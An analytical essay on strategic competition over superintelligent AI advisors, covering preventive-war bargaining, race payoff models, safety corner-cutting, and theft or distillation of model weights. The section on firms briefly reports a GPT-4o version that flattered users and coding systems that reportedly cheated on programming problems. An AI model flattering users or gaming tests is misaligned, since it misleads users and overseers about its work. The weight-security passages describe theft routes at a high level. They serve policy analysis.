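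Even with good intelligence, a rival would not know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that information about the other side's AI progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. An advisor that improves slightly each month never produces an event as distinct as a nuclear test, which seismographs can detect. The lack of a clear threshold could restrain a rival, because it can always wait for better evidence. It could also push a nervous rival to act early, for fear that the decisive month has already passed. In the earlier example of a secret project, a 28% suspicion was enough to justify an attack.

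A rival could not rely on the holder's own statements about its advisor. Fearon describes bargaining motives for exaggerating or hiding strength, and the holder might also exaggerate to attract investors or hide its progress to avoid an attack. Kreps suggests that China, for example, might expect secrecy to bring a first-mover advantage in modelling crises or in deception. The company and its government may also have opposing interests, so that one boasts about the advisor while the other plays it down. Mueller expects foreign audiences to pick out whatever fits their existing suspicions, and to trust actions over words when the two conflict. A rival that hears both accounts would probably believe the boast.

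### The dilemma of informing leaders

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers, who have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency may make preventive war less likely, while also leading states to underestimate the danger that an AI will escape human control. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This reasoning is especially relevant to an advisor, because answering questions looks more harmless than most things an AI could do.

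Better information could remove that protection. Rendall and colleagues think that the two states might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if a state could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A scientist who warns a president about powerful AI therefore faces a dilemma. The government may do nothing about safety if the president is unconvinced, but it may start to fear the rival's laboratory more than its own if the president is convinced.

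The effect of a warning about superhuman AI depends on which beliefs it changes. A briefing that says only that such AI is close and immensely powerful strengthens the first two beliefs behind an attack and doesn't change the others. An equally honest briefing could add that any lead may be short, that the country's nuclear deterrent will probably survive, and that losing control of AI would hurt both sides. Leaders who accepted all of this would have reasons for caution in developing their own AI and fewer reasons to attack a rival. But they might not accept all of it, and an official who wants a larger budget has an incentive to leave out the reassuring parts.

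Rendall and colleagues also want states to share solutions for keeping AI under control, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its system. They cite the American decision in the Cold War to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing could inform a rival's leaders about the danger and give them some evidence of good intentions. It would do less to calm a rival that mainly fears the other side's advisor will work perfectly.

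### What Washington and Beijing say and do

American officials talk as if at least the second belief were true. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned in 2021 and 2022 into a fear that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain unspecified advantages. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. They also quote President Donald Trump's claim, which the New York Times reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

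American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that really expected the winner to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. Officials may not fully believe the slogan, or they may value the sales more than they fear the risk. They also have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

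Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing. In support, they cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues write that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and an interest in competitive policies.

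This evidence is useful but limited, because a secret programme would barely change the public record. Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim about China's words and behaviour with "at any rate in public", and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A paper from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. It also calls the technology a source of risks that no country can manage alone, and describes China as open to international dialogue. But the paper reads as an argument for putting AI safety on the agenda of talks with Washington, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe in private.

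In these statements, Americans proclaim a decisive contest that China, as far as outsiders can tell, has not entered. None of the statements shows that either government is considering an attack over AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the idea of a decisive contest becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to race, whatever its leaders intend today.

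## Why rivals race, and when restraint would serve them better

A rival that fears the holder's advisor can try to build its own first. This looks less dangerous than bombing a data centre, and other countries can mistake it for ordinary industrial policy. The usual justification is that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Whether the race for an advisor fits this structure depends largely on what a state would gain by racing alone.

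### Two versions of the race

Suppose the holder and the rival each decide whether to race or show restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the side making the choice.

| Game | Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
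| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing raises a side's payoff by 1 whatever the other side does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust would not help, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

In the trust dilemma, racing alone yields only 2, perhaps because a rushed system may fail or provoke an attack. If p is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, which means p is above 50%. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could still race, because neither gains by stopping alone.

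The figures for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which then revises them. It lowers the value of racing when the other side does not (from 4 to 3), because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. It raises the value of mutual restraint (from 3 to 5), because cooperation would reduce the risk of accidents and perhaps of war. These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to show restraint too.

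Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely on the ranking of the outcomes, not the exact numbers. But the ranking is sensitive to small changes in those numbers. After the first revision, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better to race. In their example, doubts about the prize therefore make restraint the better choice only if cooperation also has real benefits.

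### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence must assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. A state could tolerate coming second if there were no such advantage, and its adversaries would have no reason to race if they didn't recognize it.

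If both assumptions hold, the racing state faces three dangers. First, its adversaries have the motive to attack that the bargaining theory describes. Second, it may lose control of the system, because only a very rapid leap in capability would produce such an advantage, which would leave engineers little time to develop controls. Third, whoever runs a system that can defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or a few security officials, also gains power over everyone else at home, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. A fast, secret project would leave the public little chance to prevent this.

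Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both restrain and 1 for each if both race. According to their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0, though their table seems to swap these two numbers. With the payoffs in the text, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side will restrain is above one in nine. Even weak verification could give a state that much confidence.

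This conclusion depends on what happens to a state that restrains alone. Let a be the advantage of restraining over racing when the other side restrains, and b the disadvantage of restraining when the other side races. Restraint is the better choice if p is above b/(a + b). Katzke and Futerman emphasise reasons to think a is large. But a decisive military advantage could also make b large, since the state left behind would be at the winner's mercy. If restraining alone yields −10 instead of 0 in the trust dilemma in the table, the required confidence rises from 50% to 92%. Mutual restraint would still be the best outcome for both, but few governments trust an adversary that much. The argument against racing is stronger if a race between two states would be nearly as bad for each as being left behind, because b is then small.

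One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how close the choice could be. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build the system. But if building it also carries an independent 12% risk of a ruinous war, the total risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.88, or about 21%, and holding back becomes slightly safer. Their assumptions make a race very dangerous, but they do not prove that it is worse than the alternative, because that depends on estimates that nobody can currently make with confidence.

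The danger at home may also deter leaders less than the model implies. A coup would harm the state, but an official who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power.

### Whether coming first would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would take everything. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. The size of the lead would matter, and large leads may be hard to get. More computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each step than the follower does. The follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation, or turn to theft and sabotage.

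The main counterargument is that a small lead could compound quickly if each system finds better algorithms for training the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. They call their case inconclusive, which seems right, since nobody knows how quickly the returns to better algorithms would diminish. Fearon doubts that nuclear deterrence could be defeated, which is another reason to think that even a large lead might not be decisive.

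Restraint is less risky if the side that comes second can survive. In the trust dilemma, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5 means a side needs to be only one-third confident, rather than one-half, that its rival will also show restraint.

Governments can also create the race they fear. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights. A government that starts to race in these conditions gives its rival a reason to do the same, and may then take the rival's response as proof that it was right.

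### Safety as the price of speed

A racing state may reach the advisor sooner by skipping safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) was the first formal model of this problem. In the model, competitors choose how much safety work to do, knowing that it slows them down, and the winner's choice determines how likely a disaster is. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the 2016 model, that model's main findings are that the danger grows when the winner has a larger advantage over the losers, when more competitors take part, and when competitors know more about each other's progress.

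Knowing how far ahead or behind they are can give laboratories more reason to cut safety work. Suppose a laboratory knows that it is three weeks behind and that skipping a month of tests would put it ahead. It has a strong temptation to skip them, and the leader, who also knows this, has a reason to skip some of its own. A laboratory that might be a week or a year behind cannot tell whether skipping tests would change the result, but it knows that skipping them would make an accident more likely. This complicates Kreps's case for a fast and visible approach to AGI. Visibility could calm a rival that fears a secret breakthrough, but it could also show close competitors how little safety work they would have to skip to win.

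In other models, fear of an accident can stop the race if it is strong enough. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two equal states that choose between cooperating on safe development and defecting. According to a later paper by the economist David Tan, the report finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI (AI that does not act as its builders intended) exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

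In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other. Each state either pauses, which removes the accident risk from its own project, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can exceed 1. The parameter σ determines how far luck can override the stronger state's lead.

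In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little luck involved (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. So even states that fear a catastrophe more than they value victory may need to trust each other in order to pause.

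A lead can make agreement harder, because the leader's restraint may encourage its rival to race. Suppose that one state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and that C is 2. The leader pauses whatever the other state does, because it would probably win anyway and fears an accident. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

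Roussel and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. Their equations show that states have less reason to race when the result depends more on luck, but they do not quite represent that uncertainty, because one of the states always wins. The 15% accident risk is a rough estimate from expert surveys, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge are very uncertain.

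Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which could make a moratorium more plausible, though they say competition still dominates. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Its polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. The evidence of public concern is good, but the evidence about governments is weaker, because most of the official actions the paper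 cites date from 2023 and 2024.

### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, two equal states are already racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π, the system works as intended and produces a prize, V, of which the other state receives a share, S. Otherwise, a catastrophe does damage D to each state. More time spent on safety research raises π, but with diminishing returns.

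The state that deploys first therefore expects a payoff of (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the state that follows expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of working, deployment costs 10, and the winner takes everything. The table shows how valuable the prize must be for each of three conditions to hold.

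| Condition | Prize needed if catastrophe costs each state 100 | Prize needed if it costs each state 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The first state expects to break even | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two states together expect to break even | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If the prize is worth 25 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the first state to deploy expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10. The follower expects −20. A state that is sure its rival will deploy therefore deploys first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prize values from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe extends the region to 62.5 without making either state more willing to wait.

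Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can hope to avoid nuclear war, so the more destructive that war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race he describes, a state that waits suffers the same catastrophe when its rival deploys.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. He says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. If the rival might hold back, the size of the catastrophe affects which choice is better. Suppose that each state gets 0 if neither deploys, and that the rival will hold back with probability r if this state waits. Waiting is then worth −20(1 − r), compared with −10 for deploying, so waiting is better if r is above 50%. If the catastrophe is a loss of 200, waiting is better if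 r is above 25%. A worse catastrophe can therefore encourage restraint, as long as each state thinks the other might hold back too.

The catastrophe also affects the decision if a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but this time it encourages racing. Suppose the state gives its own system an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, going first rather than letting the rival go first reduces the expected loss by 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first for almost any prize. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the state that fears AGI most could be in the greatest hurry to deploy it.

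For the same reasons, Tan doubts that a limited accident, which AI researchers often call a "warning shot", would stop the race. It might convince both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but it would not reduce the reward for coming first. Such an accident would help only if it persuaded governments to change the payoffs.

### Liability, sharing and verification

Tan first proposes a penalty that only the deployer would pay. Before deployment, the deployer would place money with an independent custodian, and would lose it by deploying without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty should be 2D, or 200 in the example. Going first would then be worthwhile only for a prize above 62.5, the prize at which the two states together break even.

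Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties would still help, especially against accidents that society could survive. The necessary sum may also be smaller than he suggests. His equation applies the penalty only when the system turns out to be misaligned, but his text says any uncertified deployment forfeits the money. If the loss is certain, 40 would be enough in the example. The harder problem is that Tan assumes a regulator can impose the penalty, but his players are sovereign states, and no regulator has that power over the United States and China.

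Sharing the prize instead makes coming second less painful. In the example, the incentive to deploy too early disappears if the follower receives at least 40% of the prize. The worse a catastrophe would be, the larger this share must be. At 50%, neither state wants to go first, because the deployer would bear the costs and receive no more than its rival. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a commitment to redistribute the profits from AGI. His model assumes that the winner will pay, but the commitment problem gives reason to doubt this.

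Verification has mixed effects in Tan's analysis. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years away from deployment, the leader can spend more time on safety. But a weaker state that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system, which Tan calls a "breakout". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a similar danger in knowing too much about a competitor. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with sharing, so that a state has less to fear when it learns that it is behind.

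### What changes when the prize is an advisor

Applying these models to an advisor is again an inference. An advisor may be less prone to accidents than a system that acts, yet just as valuable to own.

Suppose that the chance of success in Tan's example rises from 80% to 99% and the loss from a catastrophe is still 100. Going first is then worthwhile for a prize above 10.1, the first state breaks even at 11.1, and the two states together break even at 12.1. The suicide region almost vanishes, but the states still race because racing now has better odds. Lower risk also favors racing in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If the accident risk from racing is 3% instead of 15%, a mutual pause between equal states is stable only if they believe the loss from a catastrophe would be at least about 3.3, up from 1.6.

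It may therefore be harder to stop people from racing towards a safer system. In the simple games, greater safety raises the value of racing while the rival holds back, and can turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument also becomes somewhat weaker, because the danger of losing control is one of its three parts. The military advantage might also be smaller, since they regard autonomous action as central to superintelligence's military value.

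Other dangers would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several that do not require an AI to disobey anyone, including preventive war, deliberate misuse by whoever controls the system, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. An advisor could contribute to all of these. For example, ministers might follow its recommendations without much thought because they feared foreign ministers were doing the same. But some of these dangers fall mainly on one side. If the holder uses the advisor to bully its rival, only the rival suffers. Unlike the risk of a shared accident, this prospect gives the rival a reason to race and the holder little reason to stop.

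A share of the prize that removes the temptation to cut corners could still be far too small to prevent an attack. Under Tan's formula, the follower needs to receive only about 8% of the prize when the chance of success is 99%. In the earlier example of preventive war, the rival needed to keep more than a third of the stake to prefer peace. The models measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable.

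A close race could also make an advisor less safe. A state that is slightly behind might save time by letting its system run experiments or write and execute code without waiting for human approval. This would turn the advisor into an agent and bring back much of the original accident risk.

### Firms that race, and the governments above them

Competition between firms already affects safety. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. This makes each company's caution depend on that of its competitors, much as in a trust dilemma.

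Brundage also sees signs of corner-cutting in the shorter testing periods that companies allowed by 2025. He argues that if better procedures fully explained the shorter periods, companies would have fixed more of the known or easily discoverable problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, reportedly cheated on programming problems. These cases fit his explanation but do not prove it, since people could also be finding more faults because the products are more capable and have more users.

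Some leaders of these firms take the danger seriously. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tan's saviour premium may help explain why they kept competing. He cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Such a belief can be sincere and still speed up the race, particularly if several companies each think they are the safest.

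Firms have less at stake than states in some respects, since they have no sovereignty to lose. The winner could gain customers, investment and influence over technical standards, but a firm that comes second can usually still sell something, so the follower's share, in Tan's terms, is probably well above zero. Firms also cannot lawfully attack a competitor's data centre. They can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and a government can impose the same safety rules on all the firms in its territory. Tan's penalty for uncertified deployment is therefore much more practical for firms in one country than for rival states. It would do little to restrain a foreign competitor, which is why firms can still invoke China when they argue against regulation at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's use of this argument against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material.

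A firm's interests can also differ from its government's. Kreps warns that commercial developers follow their own timelines and incentives, so a corporate misstep could escalate a crisis that no government intended.

If Katzke and Futerman are right about the domestic danger, a government should worry about even a loyal firm's success. An advisor that understood elections, markets and military planning better than any ministry would give the firm's managers power that nobody had voted for. The government could respond with regulation, compulsory access or nationalisation. A firm that expected this might slow down because winning would be less profitable, or it might hide its progress until it was too useful to shut down.

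Nationalising a laboratory could reassure the government but alarm its rivals. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's control of such a laboratory. If American officials took it over to protect themselves from its managers, they would remove that doubt.

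## Stealing the model instead of building or attacking it

A rival that can't win the race and doesn't want a war may try to copy the advisor's weights. Copying them would leave the holder's system running as before.

Theft also costs little compared with training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. The break-in costs money too, but a state that already employs hackers has paid for most of it.

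The model's holder may never find out about the theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

### Weights, research secrets and answers

A thief can copy an advisor's weights, learn the research secrets behind them, or distil it by training another model on its answers. Copied weights are useful at once. The thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report.

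Research secrets are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They can improve every model a thief later trains, though they don't provide a working model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful, would have been such a secret before it was published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. A rival with few chips therefore has a strong reason to steal methods. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, since an engineer can give away an important idea in conversation. But a secret may be worth stealing for only a few weeks if other researchers are about to make the same discovery.

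A developer can distill a stronger model by asking it questions, without a break-in. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Distillation itself is not illegal. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model, but it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

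If the holder of a superintelligent advisor sells its answers to the public, a rival can train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it is the least provocative way to catch up. Reserving the advisor for a few ministries closes off that option, so a rival has to steal the weights or the secrets behind the model, or go without.

### What a thief still lacks

According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights fit together, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

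Running an AI advisor for a whole government all day takes many chips and software to coordinate them. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. According to The Straits Times, Washington said on 16 November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

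A stolen copy also soon falls behind. If the holder improves its advisor every few months, the thief must break in again or develop the copy further itself. It would also want the research secrets for that work, although the weights can reveal some of them.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

The 2024 RAND report introduced five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on a review of published work and interviews with about 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

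| Level | Attacks the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation.

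Later assessments place the leading laboratories around the middle of the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk apparently from 2025, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3. It also cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The case suggests that access controls can fail even for a model whose release is deliberately restricted, though gaining access to a model is not the same as copying its weights. Both ratings are outsiders' judgements, because laboratories don't publish the details needed to check them.

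No AI company appears to have reached SL5 yet. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In an essay for IFP, the RAND researchers who devised the scale propose a national programme to reach that level. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that Anthropic was the only company that wanted to protect its weights against states, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. That essay is undated, and its account of company policies may be out of date. If the leading laboratories are at SL3, a capable state that made theft a top priority would probably have a good chance of succeeding.

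An advisor could be easier to protect than today's commercial models. RAND assumes that many customers need to reach a model online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A government could put its advisor in a sealed building and give only a few dozen people access. The government would then lose income from customers, and its researchers would find the system harder to use and improve.

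### What courts have proved and what companies allege

The best-documented recent prosecution concerns the technology for running AI, not a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports that a federal jury in California convicted Linwei Ding in January on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential information while secretly working with two technology companies in Beijing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists what he took, including details of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Someone with a model's stolen weights might need this kind of knowledge to run them at scale.

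In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. The case proved that an employee took valuable secrets, but it did not prove that Beijing directed him.

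The evidence for the distillation cases is weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026).

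OpenAI said it had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anonymous sources have since claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has independently published the account records or training data that could confirm this, and two models may give similar answers even if neither learned from the other.

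The evidence that Chinese developers use American models' answers in general is stronger, because the documents Reuters reviewed include the developers' own papers and patents. The dispute is over how they get the answers and whether this amounts to theft. The Straits Times reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

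Better defences at one company may push distillers towards another. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards reduced the data that distillers collected from its models by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK say the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. If that is true, a company that protects its own model can still lose its lead when distillers copy a competitor's less protected one.

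None of these cases establishes that a state stole a leading model's weights. That is only modest reassurance, since a state that succeeded would try to keep the theft from being discovered.

### How a chance of theft changes the decision to attack

In the worked example of preventive war, the rival preferred peace if it expected to keep more than a third of the stake after the advisor arrived. Suppose that stealing the weights would restore parity and give the rival half the stake, while a failed theft would leave it with a tenth. If s is the chance of success, the rival's expected share from attempting theft is 0.5s + 0.1(1 − s), or 0.1 + 0.4s. This exceeds a third, making theft better than war for the rival, when s is above about 58%.

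| Chance that theft succeeds | Expected share after the advisor arrives | Most that peace can offer | Value of attacking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1.9 | 4 | Attack |
| 20% | 0.18 | 2.6 | 4 | Attack |
| 58% | 0.33 | 4.0 | 4 | Neither |
| 80% | 0.42 | 4.8 | 4 | Peace |

A rival that thinks its spies have an 80% chance of stealing the model can therefore let the holder finish the advisor. If better security cuts that chance to 20%, the incentive to attack returns, even though the holder hasn't threatened anyone. Delaney makes a similar argument about superintelligence. If a trailing state can keep stealing the leader's weights, the leader may never gain a large advantage, in which case the trailing state has no need to attack.

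As before, a small risk of nuclear war, here about 1.4%, would cancel the gain from attacking.

The calculation also assumes that a stolen advisor is as useful as the original. If the rival has too few chips and theft would restore only 40% of the stake, the chance of success it needs rises to 78%. If theft would restore only 30%, even certain success is not enough. Restrictions on chips therefore make theft less reassuring to the rival, and might make it more interested in attacking.

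Later versions of the advisor matter for the same reason. Suppose theft is certain to succeed, but the stolen copy preserves parity for only three of the nine years after the advisor arrives, and the rival's share then falls to a tenth. Peace is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 = 3.1, so attacking is still better. Peace would be better only if the copy preserved parity for more than five years, or if the rival were confident of stealing later versions too.

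Timing also complicates theft, because the finished weights don't exist until training ends, and by then it may be too late to attack. The rival may therefore have to choose between war and theft before it knows whether the theft will work. If it can find out in time, it has a reason to try theft first and attack if that fails. An 80% chance that the theft succeeds would then still leave a 20% chance of war, and a holder that catches the thieves may make an attack more likely.

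### Why theft may make the holder hide or strike

The prospect of theft reduces the holder's reward for building an advisor. In the earlier illustration, a holder that completed the project in secret received 8.6 over ten years, compared with 5 without one. If theft is certain to restore parity, a holder that builds the advisor receives 0.5 a year, or 5 in total, before development costs. With a 58% chance of theft, it expects about 6.5. A government that wants the advisor mainly for the power it gives over others might then invest less, which would slow the race. A company that expects to earn enough from customers might build it anyway.

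The holder could also respond by hiding the project. This protects the weights but could lead the rival to attack on suspicion alone, as in the earlier example of a secret project.

Once a theft has succeeded, the holder becomes the side that expects to lose power. Suppose it discovers the theft just after it has started using the advisor, while the rival is still assembling the chips to run its copy. Nine years remain, and the holder has a 90% chance of winning a war that would do it damage equal to one year of the whole stake. War is worth 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 to the holder. Peace is worth at most the whole stake for one year and half of it for the next eight, or 5, so the holder has a reason to attack. It may not find every copy of the stolen file, but it could bomb the data centres that would run the model. The risk of nuclear war would restrain the holder too.

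An undetected theft could cause a different kind of war. The holder would believe it was far ahead and demand large concessions. The rival, knowing it had the same advisor, would refuse. It could prove its strength by revealing the theft, but the holder might then improve its security or strike the rival's data centres. This is the problem of private information that Fearon describes.

### Whether weaker security could keep the peace

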